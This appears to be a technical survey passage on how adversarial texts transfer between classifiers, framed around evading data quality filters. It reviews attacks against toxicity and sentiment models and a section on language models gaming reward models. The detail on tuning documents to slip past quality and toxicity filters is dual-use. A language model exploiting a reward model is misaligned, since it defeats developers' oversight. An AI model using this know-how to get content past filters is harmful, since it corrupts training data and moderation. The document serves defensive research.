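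A feature is useful but fragile if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative. For a quality filter, the presence of a certain technical term might be such a feature, because good pages contain the term more often but anyone can add it to a bad page. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, including fragile ones.

To show that fragile features carry real information, the team took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule. They then labelled each picture with that wrong class, so its visible cues pointed to the wrong answer. New networks trained on these pictures classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. When the team picked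 the wrong classes at random, which made the visible cues uninformative instead of misleading, accuracy was 63.3%. The small alterations must have contained patterns that help to recognise real photographs.

The team then trained five network architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The architectures that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. With only five architectures, this is suggestive at best, but we would expect it if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features.

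Two published responses limit the claim. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) notes that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, he attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. The objection largely does not apply to the fixed-rule version, because its robust features point to the wrong class and would lower accuracy on real photographs.

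*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by Nakkiran (2019), shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single model. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still classified them correctly. The altered images fooled the network under attack about 99% of the time but fooled a newly trained one only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how he limited the size of the changes. Standard attacks transferred in 52.1% and 82.5% of cases, respectively. New networks trained on his images with the wrong labels classified fewer than 3% of ordinary photographs correctly, because they had learned to associate what the images visibly showed with those labels.

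Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule solves it even under large changes to the pixels. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test image when the pixels were changed by about one-ninetieth of what the linear rule can withstand. Stopping training early avoided the problem.

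*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that the original team had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from real patterns. It took Nakkiran's result as support for the team's account of transfer, since examples without learnable patterns did not transfer. Both sides agree on this, and it is the point that matters for filters. Ratings from an annotator model contain errors, and a filter that memorises them will have its own quirks. Edits that exploit those quirks should fail on another filter, but edits that exploit patterns common to good pages everywhere should still work. Nakkiran had to train ten extra networks to get examples free of shared patterns, which suggests that ordinary tuning exploits both quirks and shared patterns.

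*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides the fragile features further. Some are entangled with robust ones, such as small patterns that occur within larger, meaningful ones. Others are artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the robust features. In web text, a word that textbooks have to use would be entangled, and the footer of a website that happens to supply many of the good training pages would be an artefact. A private filter trained on other sites would very probably learn the word but might never learn the footer.

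### From pixels to words

Most research on transfer concerns images, as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* notes, and parts of the explanation depend on properties of images. The survey describes adversarial examples as imperceptibly different from inputs that the model gets right. An attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, but a reader can see every replaced word. The limit ε on the size of a change therefore has no direct counterpart in text. Researchers instead cap the share of words that may change or require that the meaning stay the same, and only the second condition corresponds to what makes a document adversarial.

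Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's fragility relative to the changes the adversary may make. A page's overall style is robust if the adversary may only substitute synonyms, but fragile if the adversary may rewrite the whole page while keeping its claims.

How easily a classifier is fooled can also depend on how many features the attack changes. In the digit experiment, small changes easily fooled random forests (collections of decision trees). One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's answer. An attack that shifts nearly every pixel will change the result of some such check on almost every path through the trees. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where attacks changed at most 30 of 5,000 features. Word replacement also changes few features, so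 findings about image attacks that slightly change every pixel may not apply to it.

Classifiers for the same images usually take the same pixels as input, and the analysis by Demontis and colleagues relies on that shared input. Text filters may divide a text into different units. A fastText filter counts words and word pairs, while a transformer processes word fragments in order, so their gradients cannot be compared input by input. An experimenter can instead make the same edits to a set of documents, record how much each filter's score changes, and correlate the two sets of changes.

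The straight-line approximation is also less reliable for text. It is exact for the toy filter above, but replacing a word makes a transformer's input jump, and the effect on the score depends on the surrounding words. The same replacement may raise the score of one page and lower that of another. For transformer filters, the cosine gives reason to expect some transfer, but the amount has to be measured by experiment.

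## Classifiers that differ in seed, architecture or tokenization

A developer who trains a private filter on the same labels as a public one can still change the random seed, the architecture, or how the filter splits text into units. Yuan and colleagues measured the effects of these changes in the most detail. They trained 63 classifiers on the same texts and tested how well texts altered to fool one also fooled the others.

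### Sixty-three classifiers, one difference at a time

Sixty of the classifiers are LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs or convolutional networks (CNNs), all standard kinds of neural network before transformers. An LSTM reads a text one unit at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. A bidirectional LSTM does this in both directions. A CNN detects short patterns of adjacent units. The team built each kind with one, two or four layers, and also built CNNs with six.

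The classifiers also differ in their input. Some take whole words, each represented by a vector (its embedding). These vectors start out random or are copied from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, three public collections trained on large amounts of text. (The classifiers that use fastText's vectors are LSTMs and CNNs, not the simple averaging classifier that DCLM uses.) Other classifiers take single characters. A third group takes both words and characters, starting from ELMo, a pretrained network that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. The remaining three, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a lighter version of BERT), are pretrained transformers that split text into word pieces.

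Two automatic attacks altered the texts by swapping words for dictionary synonyms with the same part of speech. PWWS, a greedy method, estimates how much each replacement would affect the classifier and makes the most effective ones first. The other attack, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of altered versions of a text and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. The synonyms do not always suit the context. In one news item that fooled all 63 classifiers, "President Bush" had become "Chairman Bush".

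To isolate a factor, the team compared classifiers that differ in only that factor. For example, to measure the effect of architecture on transfer to a two-layer LSTM with random word vectors, they used texts tuned against a bidirectional LSTM and a CNN that also have two layers and random word vectors. They subtracted each transfer rate from the target's base transfer rate and averaged the results over all suitable pairs. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

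| What differs | News, PWWS | News, genetic algorithm | Movie reviews, PWWS | Movie reviews, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column of the table. Under PWWS the gaps are large, and on news, changing the classifier's tokenization protects it about four times as much as changing its depth. The table does not cover classifiers that differ in several ways at once, and the drops may not add up.

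With the genetic algorithm, the drops nearly disappear. The paper gives no reason, and two opposite explanations fit. The genetic algorithm is the stronger attack. When both attacks could query each target directly, it succeeded on 82% of news items and PWWS on 69%. When the target was BERT, the rates were 66% and 33%. Its texts may exploit weaknesses that all the classifiers share, in which case they would transfer about equally well to a retrained copy and to a different architecture. Alternatively, its partly random search may exploit quirks of the surrogate, so that few of its texts fool even a retrained copy. The drops would then be small because a drop cannot exceed the base rate. A private filter would be more vulnerable to transferred texts under the first explanation than under the second.

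### A new seed and nothing else

When the PWWS attack was run on news texts, those tuned against one LSTM fooled another LSTM 44.8% of the time on average. The average was 42.0% among bidirectional LSTMs, 44.2% among CNNs and 39.6% among the three BERT-type models. These averages cover classifiers that differ in word vectors, tokenization and depth as well as seed, so they understate how often texts transfer when only the seed differs.

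An appendix gives the transfer rates for individual pairs, including each classifier paired with itself. The self-paired rates are well below 100% even though every text in the test had fooled the surrogate, so the target must be a second copy trained from another seed. For bidirectional LSTMs with fastText vectors, the rate is 53% with one layer, 69% with two and 54% with four. It is 69% for a one-layer CNN with fastText vectors and 67% for a four-layer CNN with word2vec vectors. For these word-based classifiers, about a third to a half of the altered texts fail to transfer when only the seed changes.

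Each of these rates comes from a single pair of copies, so the differences between them are probably partly due to chance. A retrained copy isn't always the easiest classifier to fool. Texts tuned against the four-layer bidirectional LSTM with fastText vectors fooled its retrained copy 54% of the time and the version with word2vec vectors 66% of the time.

Changing the seed should reduce transfer much less for some of today's public filters than for an LSTM. An LSTM starts from random weights, and training can end at many different solutions. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a linear regression on a frozen backbone, and a linear regression has one best solution for a given set of training pages, whatever its starting weights. A developer who retrained it on the same pages with another seed would get nearly the same filter, and nearly every adversarial document would transfer. Training on a fresh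 sample of pages would change the weights a little more, but with 410,000 rated pages, the result depends little on which pages are sampled.

### Words, characters and word pieces

Tokenization has the largest effect in every column of the table above, and the average rates for different kinds of input suggest why. The figures below are the percentages of PWWS-altered news items that fooled each kind of target. Each row shows the kind of classifier the attack tuned the texts against.

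| Tuned against | Words, random vectors | Words, fastText vectors | Characters | ELMo | BERT-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random vectors | 45.7 | 43.4 | 21.4 | 31.5 | 16.6 |
| Words, fastText vectors | 48.1 | 48.8 | 22.2 | 33.0 | 16.9 |
| Characters | 26.1 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 18.6 |
| ELMo | 40.6 | 40.5 | 25.6 | 67.9 | 21.6 |
| BERT-type | 34.8 | 34.8 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

Adversarial documents made to fool one word-based classifier also fool another nearly half the time, whichever word vectors the classifiers use. Between word-based and character-based classifiers, the rate falls to 21–26% in both directions. Character-based classifiers are therefore hard to attack with documents made to fool word-based ones, and are poor surrogates for attacking them.

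Part of the reason may be gaps in vocabulary. The appendix shows how much the scores of 21 one-layer classifiers changed when the team replaced "Storage" in the HP headline with each of eight substitutes. For every word-based classifier, five of the substitutes, including "entrepot", "storehouse" and "warehousing", changed the score by exactly the same amount. This would happen if none of the five were in the classifier's vocabulary, because it would represent them all with the same "unknown word" vector. Swapping in a rare synonym then has the same effect as deleting the original word. Word-based classifiers trained on the same news items have the same gaps, so the swap works on all of these classifiers. A character-based classifier still receives the letters of a rare word, and a transformer receives its pieces. In the same test, the character-based classifiers' scores varied with the substitute.

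If this is right, the drop of nearly 29 points overstates the effect tokenization would have between two modern quality filters. Transformer filters all use word pieces, and their sets of pieces are similar. Filters that use whole words, such as DCLM's, usually learn from far more text and should have fewer gaps in their vocabulary. The contrast is larger between a fastText filter and a transformer, which also differ in architecture and pretraining.

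### Stronger transfer in one direction

Transfer between older networks and BERT-type models is lopsided. These are the average rates, in percent, by architecture, again for news items under PWWS.

| Tuned against | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
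| BERT-type | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Texts tuned against an LSTM fooled a BERT-type model 19.0% of the time, and texts tuned against a BERT-type model fooled an LSTM 35.7% of the time. BERT-type models are somewhat harder to fool in general, but that explains only part of the gap. BERT-tuned texts fooled LSTMs 80% as often as LSTM-tuned texts did on average (35.7% versus 44.8%), while LSTM-tuned texts fooled BERT-type models only 48% as often as BERT-tuned texts did (19.0% versus 39.6%).

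Yuan and colleagues attribute the resistance of BERT-type models to pretraining on large amounts of text, word-piece tokenization, and reliance on many words. An attack on an LSTM stops after replacing the few keywords the LSTM depends on, which leaves most of BERT's evidence in place. An attack on BERT has to replace more of the evidence, probably including the LSTM's keywords. Selection may also contribute, because PWWS succeeds less often against BERT. The texts that do fool BERT are probably easier to attack, so they would fool an LSTM more often too.

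The three BERT-type models also differ in how often transferred texts fool them. Texts tuned against the two-layer bidirectional LSTM with fastText vectors fooled BERT 13% of the time, RoBERTa 20% and ALBERT 25%.

If the pattern carries over to filters, a private transformer filter gains a lot of protection against documents tuned on a public fastText filter, but a private fastText filter gains less against documents tuned on a public transformer. The evidence is indirect because none of the 63 classifiers is a plain fastText model. A fastText filter has even less access to context than an LSTM with fastText vectors, so keyword attacks are more likely to work on it.

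### Texts tuned against several classifiers

Yuan and colleagues also tuned texts against ensembles of surrogates, averaging the classifiers' outputs. They chose the members with a second genetic algorithm, which looked for a small group where, for every target, the texts tuned against at least one member fooled that target often. For comparison, a senior researcher picked groups by hand, starting with the classifier whose texts transferred best and adding ones that differed from it.

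Ensembles had higher transfer rates than single surrogates on classifiers outside the group. The algorithm's groups mostly did better than the hand-picked ones, especially when the groups were small. Each added member raised the transfer rate, but the gains were small beyond six. In some cases the ensemble's transfer rate exceeded the average base transfer rate. A typical group of six for news has RoBERTa, two LSTMs, one bidirectional LSTM and two CNNs. The LSTMs and CNNs use a mix of word vectors and ELMo.

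The targets in this test were not entirely new, because the algorithm had used transfer rates to them when it chose the ensemble's members. A further experiment tested three classifiers that had played no part in the process. As with news and movie reviews, the team derived synonym rules from a six-member ensemble, this time on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The rules fooled the three classifiers 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4% of the time, compared with 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7% for an attack that queried each classifier about 24 times per text. But these classifiers, too, were all trained on the same data, and a private filter might have been trained on different data.

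Ensembles also helped in a test on longer texts from a different field, authorship attribution, in which a classifier predicts who wrote an anonymous text from its style. In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) altered passages of about 500 words to make such a classifier name the wrong author. They tuned the passages against a random forest, a linear support vector machine (SVM), or an ensemble of ten linear SVMs that each used 30 randomly chosen style features. They then tested the passages on eleven classifiers, four of which used other sets of features.

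| Tuned against | Passages that fooled the same type | Average over all eleven | Average without the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% (the same copy) | 18.3% | 10.7% |
| Random forest | 28.2% (retrained) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| Ensemble of SVMs | 71.9% (retrained) | 38.0% | 34.6% |

The ensemble's average is 1.7 times the random forest's and 2.1 times the SVM's, as Haroon and colleagues report. The SVM's average includes a test on the classifier that the attack was tuned against, which raises it. Without the same-type tests, the ensemble's average is about 1.6 times the random forest's and about 3.2 times the SVM's. All these percentages count every altered passage, including any that failed to fool the surrogate, so they are lower than the transfer rates defined earlier. But they also count passages whose originals the target had already attributed to the wrong author, which raises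 them.

How much a new seed reduces transfer depends on the kind of classifier. A random forest retrained with a new seed was fooled by only 28.2% of the passages and an SVM by 26.2%, so changing the seed protected the forest almost as well as changing the algorithm. By contrast, 71.9% of the passages that fooled an ensemble averaging many members also fooled its retrained version, since such an ensemble has fewer quirks of its own for an attack to exploit. This agrees with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that attacks transfer better from surrogates whose scores vary less between training samples.

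Passages tuned against the linear SVM fooled another SVM with different features and a curved decision boundary only 5% of the time. Haroon and colleagues built 40 ensembles whose members disagreed to different degrees, and attacks tuned against the ensembles with the most disagreement transferred worst. They suspect that this is particular to their attack, because it is guided by the ensemble's confidence, which is low when the members disagree.

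Better transfer came with larger changes to the text. The researchers compared each passage with its original using METEOR, which measures overlap in wording and meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages tuned against the ensemble scored 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the random forest and 0.40 for the SVM. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from heavier rewriting. Neutral rewrites with equally heavy changes would separate this effect from that of tuning against the ensemble, but the study does not include any.

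### Smaller edits and longer texts

Transfer rates can also be close to zero. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by their importance to a classifier and replaces them with close synonyms, one at a time, until the classifier changes its answer. They ran it on IMDB movie reviews, which average 215 words, and on SNLI, where the sentence that the attack alters averages eight words. They then took the altered texts that fooled one classifier and measured how accurately two others classified them. The table shows these results as error rates, alongside each target's error rate on unaltered texts. Two of the SNLI classifiers, InferSent and ESIM, are older networks for comparing sentences.

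| Data | Tuned against | Target | Errors on unaltered texts | Errors on altered texts | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | LSTM | 10.2% | 15.1% | 4.9 |
| IMDB | CNN | BERT | 9.1% | 9.8% | 0.7 |
| IMDB | LSTM | CNN | 10.8% | 25.1% | 14.3 |
| IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 9.1% | 12.1% | 3.0 |
| IMDB | BERT | CNN | 10.8% | 15.9% | 5.1 |
| IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 10.2% | 14.9% | 4.7 |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM | 13.5% | 37.3% | 23.8 |
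| SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 10.6% | 32.3% | 21.7 |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 15.7% | 50.6% | 34.9 |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 10.6% | 40.7% | 30.1 |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent | 15.7% | 41.8% | 26.1 |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 13.5% | 45.4% | 31.9 |

On movie reviews, most of the altered texts that fooled one classifier did not fool another. BERT misclassified 9.8% of the reviews altered to fool the CNN and 9.1% of unaltered ones. The attack may have raised BERT's error rate by slightly more than this 0.7-point difference, because it starts from reviews that the CNN classified correctly, which are probably easier than average for BERT too. The increase cannot exceed 9.8 points.

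TextFooler stops as soon as the surrogate changes its prediction, and on IMDB it changed only 3.5% to 6.1% of the words. The resulting texts barely cross the surrogate's decision threshold, so they often fail to cross another classifier's. For the same reason, Haroon and colleagues modified their attack to continue after it had fooled the surrogate.

The higher rates on SNLI partly reflect edits that changed the correct answer. Human labels for a sample of altered SNLI texts matched those for the originals only 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the attack changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". A description of a running child entails only the original sentence, so a second classifier that changes its answer is right, but the test counts it as fooled.

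They also conclude that texts tuned against BERT, the most accurate classifier, transfer best, but the table gives little support for this. On IMDB, texts tuned against the LSTM fooled the CNN more often than texts tuned against BERT did, and texts tuned against the CNN fooled the LSTM about as often as those tuned against BERT did. On SNLI, texts tuned against BERT were the most effective against ESIM but not against InferSent.

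All these studies date from 2019 to 2021, and they mostly used short texts and older models. The news items average 43 words and the movie reviews in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues about 20, while the web pages that filters score are usually much longer. Pretrained transformers have largely replaced LSTMs and CNNs, and BERT itself dates from 2018. The measured rates are therefore poor predictors of the rates for a current filter. The finding that adversarial texts transfer less well between classifiers that differ more is more likely to hold than any particular percentage.

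It is unclear whether longer texts raise or lower the transfer rate. In the TextFooler test, IMDB has the longest texts and the lowest transfer rate, but it also differs from SNLI in task, classifiers and how easily an edit changes the correct answer.

### Filters built on the same backbone

Some current filters share a pretrained backbone, as NVIDIA's educational-quality filters do with FineWeb-Edu. Most of the older classifiers had no such common component.

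The results for ELMo suggest that adversarial texts transfer more often between classifiers that share a pretrained network. All the ELMo-based classifiers start from the same pretrained ELMo network, although the layers on top differ in kind and number. Texts tuned against one of them fooled another 67.9% of the time on average, the highest rate for any type of input. The average among BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have similar architectures but were pretrained separately, is 39.6%. Texts tuned against other kinds of classifier fooled the ELMo classifiers only 30% to 41% of the time, so the ELMo classifiers are not simply easy to fool.

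For a filter with a frozen backbone and a linear layer on top, the reason is visible in the arithmetic. Let h(D) be the list of numbers that the backbone produces for document D. The public and private filters give it the scores

public score = wₛ · h(D) + bₛ

private score = wₜ · h(D) + bₜ

where w is each filter's list of learned weights and b a constant. If an edit turns D into D′, the private score changes by wₜ · (h(D′) − h(D)). An attacker can compute the difference in brackets exactly, because the backbone is public, and only wₜ remains unknown. If both filters learned to recognise educational text, their weights probably point in similar directions. In the extreme case where a bad page has the same h as a good one, every filter with that frozen backbone gives the two pages the same score, whatever labels it learned from.

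Fine-tuning the backbone, which continues training its weights on the filter's own task, weakens this link. Pal and Tople (2020) measured by how much in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*. They assumed that the attacker knows the public model underlying a private classifier and can send the classifier a limited number of queries. Someone who edits a web page and never sees the private filter's scores has less access than this, so the paper's attack rates are not transfer rates.

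The private classifiers were LSTMs that separated real from fake news. The attacker queried a private classifier with single words and trained a stand-in on the scores it returned. The researchers then compared the two classifiers on the rest of the private classifier's 43,348-word vocabulary. With 10,000 queried words, the two agreed on 95.5% of the remaining words if the private classifier had kept its GloVe word vectors frozen, 73.2% if it had fine-tuned them, and 56.6%, little better than guessing, if it had started from random vectors. With 1,000 queried words, the figures were 89.3%, 62.4% and 52.5%.

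Yet the frozen classifier was harder to fool. By changing at most 20% of the words, the attack made the fine-tuned classifier label 70.5% of fake articles as real, compared with 54.1% for the frozen one. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned classifier behaved more like a sum of word scores. Adding up each article's word scores recovered its correct label 97.4% of the time with the fine-tuned classifier's scores and 85.8% with the frozen one's. Knowing the backbone helps an attacker predict a classifier's behavior, but how easily the classifier is fooled also depends on what it learned on top of the backbone.

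The word-swapping attack did not work on a classifier built on BERT, so Pal and Tople used the public version of BERT to attack it. They had fine-tuned the classifier's BERT very lightly, and its output stayed close to the public version's. They added sentences to fake articles to move the public BERT's output toward its output for a real article, and the classifier's accuracy on the fake articles fell from 100% to 61%. Much more aggressive fine-tuning would make this attack harder, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy on ordinary articles from 92% to 70%, and a filter with that error rate would lose its developer more good text than most attacks would.

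The clearest separation of backbone and seed comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers train language models to raise this score, and like someone tuning documents against a filter, a language model sometimes finds answers that score well without being good. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a T5 transformer from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same task data, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

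On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. On one summarization task, accuracy for the largest size was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the models were used to select answers. A language model wrote up to 64 candidate answers, one reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the other reward models scored that answer. Those from the same pretraining run also overrated it, though less than the model that had selected it. Models from a different pretraining run scored it significantly lower, and this gap did not close as the models grew. Given 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs also scored different answers highest more than half the time.

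For filters, this suggests that fine-tuning a public backbone again with a new seed gives less protection than switching to another backbone, even one with the same design. The analogy is loose, because the experiment measures scores, not threshold crossings, and choosing the best of 64 answers is a weaker form of tuning than editing a document word by word. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which applies more pressure, the reward models' scores differed more, and those from different pretraining runs differed most. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews methods against this kind of exploitation, reports a similar result from one comparison. Ensembles whose members each slightly adjust the backbone's weights resisted exploitation better than ensembles that differ only in a linear layer on top.

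Ensembles of five reward models from separate pretraining runs were harder to exploit than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and both were harder to exploit than a single model. But language models tuned against any of them still learned to write summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality. Every member of the ensemble made the same mistake, presumably because all of them had learned from the same labels.

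## Classifiers trained on different labels

A developer can avoid copying the labelling mistakes behind a public filter by training a private filter on different labels. These could come from another model rating the same pages, or from a different question, such as whether a page resembles a set of reference texts rather than whether it teaches something. The most direct tests of how different labels affect transfer involve toxicity and sentiment classifiers. For quality filters, researchers have mostly measured how often two filters agree about ordinary web pages, which doesn't reliably predict whether adversarial documents transfer between them.

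### Toxicity classifiers with different scopes

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiment, discussed earlier for its Jigsaw results, also pairs classifiers with different labels. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on 50,000 texts from either Jigsaw or ToxiGen, which gave them four surrogates. They then attacked each surrogate on 7,400 test texts, using its gradients to choose replacement words, and fooled the surrogates on 33% to 69% of the texts. The target, Llama Guard 2, defines what to flag by its own list of eleven categories of unsafe content rather than by either dataset's labels.

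| Texts tuned against | Transfer rate, toxic texts | Transfer rate, all texts | Llama Guard 2's accuracy, altered texts | Llama Guard 2's accuracy, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 26.3 | 3.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 18.9 | 1.8 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 42.2 | 14.6 | 60.6 | 68.5 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 30.8 | 8.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

In the Jigsaw rows, the transfer rate is at most 3% and accuracy barely falls, but the low transfer rate comes from a difference in what the labels cover and is not evidence of robustness. Jigsaw's raters marked comments as toxic for being rude or insulting, while Llama Guard's categories do not cover ordinary rudeness, as the researchers point out. Llama Guard recognises only about 6.5% of the toxic comments. Its overall accuracy of 90.5% is lower than the 92% a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless. A developer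 who relied on Llama Guard to keep this kind of abuse out of a corpus would let in more than nine in ten abusive comments, even if no one had tuned them to evade it.

ToxiGen is a better test because its hateful statements about minority groups fall under Llama Guard's category for hate. Transfer was higher, at 8% to 15% overall and 31% to 42% for toxic statements. The overall rate is lower because the edits rarely made Llama Guard flag a harmless statement. Even here, the two definitions only partly match. About half of the ToxiGen texts are toxic. If Llama Guard accepts harmless ones as reliably as it does on Jigsaw, its accuracy of 68.5% means it recognises only about 40% of the toxic ones. The edits would cut that to between 23% and 28%, so Llama Guard would miss most of the toxic statements that get past it even without the edits.

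The researchers conclude that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture. Switching from Jigsaw to ToxiGen multiplies the overall transfer rates by about 4.6, which seems to support the claim about the dataset. But switching the surrogate from RoBERTa to BERT also multiplies them by about 1.7 on both datasets. For toxic texts alone, the two effects are similar in size, at about 1.6 times for the dataset and 1.4 times for the surrogate.

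The toxic Jigsaw rates are also very uncertain because Llama Guard caught only about 38 of the 583 toxic comments in the sample. The reported rates are consistent with 10 of 38 comments for BERT and 7 of 37 for RoBERTa, and a difference of three comments could easily be due to chance. The ToxiGen rates come from many more toxic statements, so the gap there between 42% and 31% is probably real. Every test targeted Llama Guard 2, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only the target's labels change.

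Another part of the same study suggests that some weaknesses come from the pretrained network and persist when the labels change. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, units that relate the words of a text to one another in different ways. The researchers switched off BERT's 144 heads one at a time to find out which ones the attack exploited. The same head was the most exploited on both datasets, and switching it off restored 50.5 points of accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments and 23.6 points on altered ToxiGen statements. RoBERTa also had one head that was the most exploited on both datasets, in a different layer from BERT's. In Llama Guard 2, the most exploited head was in the second of 32 layers. These results fit the earlier evidence that classifiers built on the same backbone are vulnerable to the same edits. However, the study does not directly test whether texts tuned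 against the Jigsaw version of BERT also fool the ToxiGen version.

The researchers also attacked Llama Guard 2 directly with 2,000 ToxiGen statements and report success on 1,609 (80%). At its usual accuracy, Llama Guard would classify only about 1,400 of the 2,000 correctly without an attack, so the count must include some statements that it already misclassified. If the count includes all of its roughly 600 ordinary errors, the attack caused errors on about 1,000 of the other 1,400, or some 70%. Texts tuned against other classifiers succeeded much less often. Still, the 31% to 42% success rate for toxic statements is perhaps half that of a direct attack, well above the "negligible" transfer that the researchers describe.

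### Swapping the dataset and swapping the architecture

Sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative, allow a cleaner comparison of the two changes. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for a short phrase that makes a classifier misjudge almost any review it is placed in front of. They produced fluent phrases with a text generator, excluded words that express sentiment, and used the classifier's gradients to guide the search toward phrases that caused more errors. Their best eight-word phrases cut the accuracy of an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from movie reviews, from 89% to 27% on positive reviews and from 83% to 9% on negative ones.

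They then tested phrases on classifiers that had not been used in the search. Two tests changed only the architecture, and two changed only the dataset. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, so a larger number means more transfer.

| What differs | Tuned against | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.9 | 51.2 |
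| Architecture | BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| Dataset | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| Dataset | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

The losses range from 14 to 51 points for a new architecture and from 18 to 34 for a new dataset, with averages of 33 and 28. The phrases still worked after either change, and neither change clearly protected better than the other. Getting bad text past a filter is most like making a negative review look positive. For that attack, the average loss is 38 points for a new architecture and 24 for a new dataset, which weakly suggests that the dataset matters more. But the two architecture figures behind that average are 51 and 25, so the direction of transfer makes a larger difference than the 14 points between the averages. The results do not support the claim that architecture has no effect.

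Phrases of a few words, tuned on short sentences, lowered the IMDB classifier's score by 18 to 29 points, even though IMDB reviews average more than 200 words.

However, both datasets label the same kind of text by sentiment, so an LSTM trained on either has to learn to separate praise from complaint, whoever assigned the labels. Similarly, a private filter trained on labels from a new annotator model with the old instructions has to learn a distinction similar to the one the old labels taught. Training a filter to judge pages by a different criterion is a bigger change than switching the dataset or the annotator in these cases.

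### Services that other companies trained

Adversarial texts can also be tested on commercial services, whose training data the attacker does not know. For *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) altered texts with small misspellings and near-synonyms until a surrogate classifier (logistic regression, a CNN or an LSTM) changed its output, then submitted them to outside services. Movie reviews went to the sentiment services of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and to a fastText model that Facebook had trained on Amazon product reviews. Toxic comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia collection went to Google's Perspective and to detectors from Aylien and ParallelDots. The team also trained two toxicity targets on the same Jigsaw comments, using tools from IBM and Facebook, so these differ from the surrogates in design but not in labels.

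The table shows each target's ordinary error rate beside the share of altered texts that fooled it, averaged over the three surrogates. The figures for reviews are the IMDB results.

| Target | Errors on ordinary texts | Altered texts that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: Google | 14.7% | 21.0% |
| Reviews: IBM | 10.4% | 21.0% |
| Reviews: Microsoft | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Reviews: Amazon | 24.7% | 21.4% |
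| Reviews: fastText, trained on product reviews | 13.3% | 22.4% |
| Toxicity: Perspective | 1.3% | 29.2% |
| Toxicity: Aylien | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Toxicity: ParallelDots | 27.6% | 44.4% |
| Toxicity: IBM, trained on the same comments | 14.7% | 28.6% |
| Toxicity: fastText, trained on the same comments | 15.7% | 26.9% |

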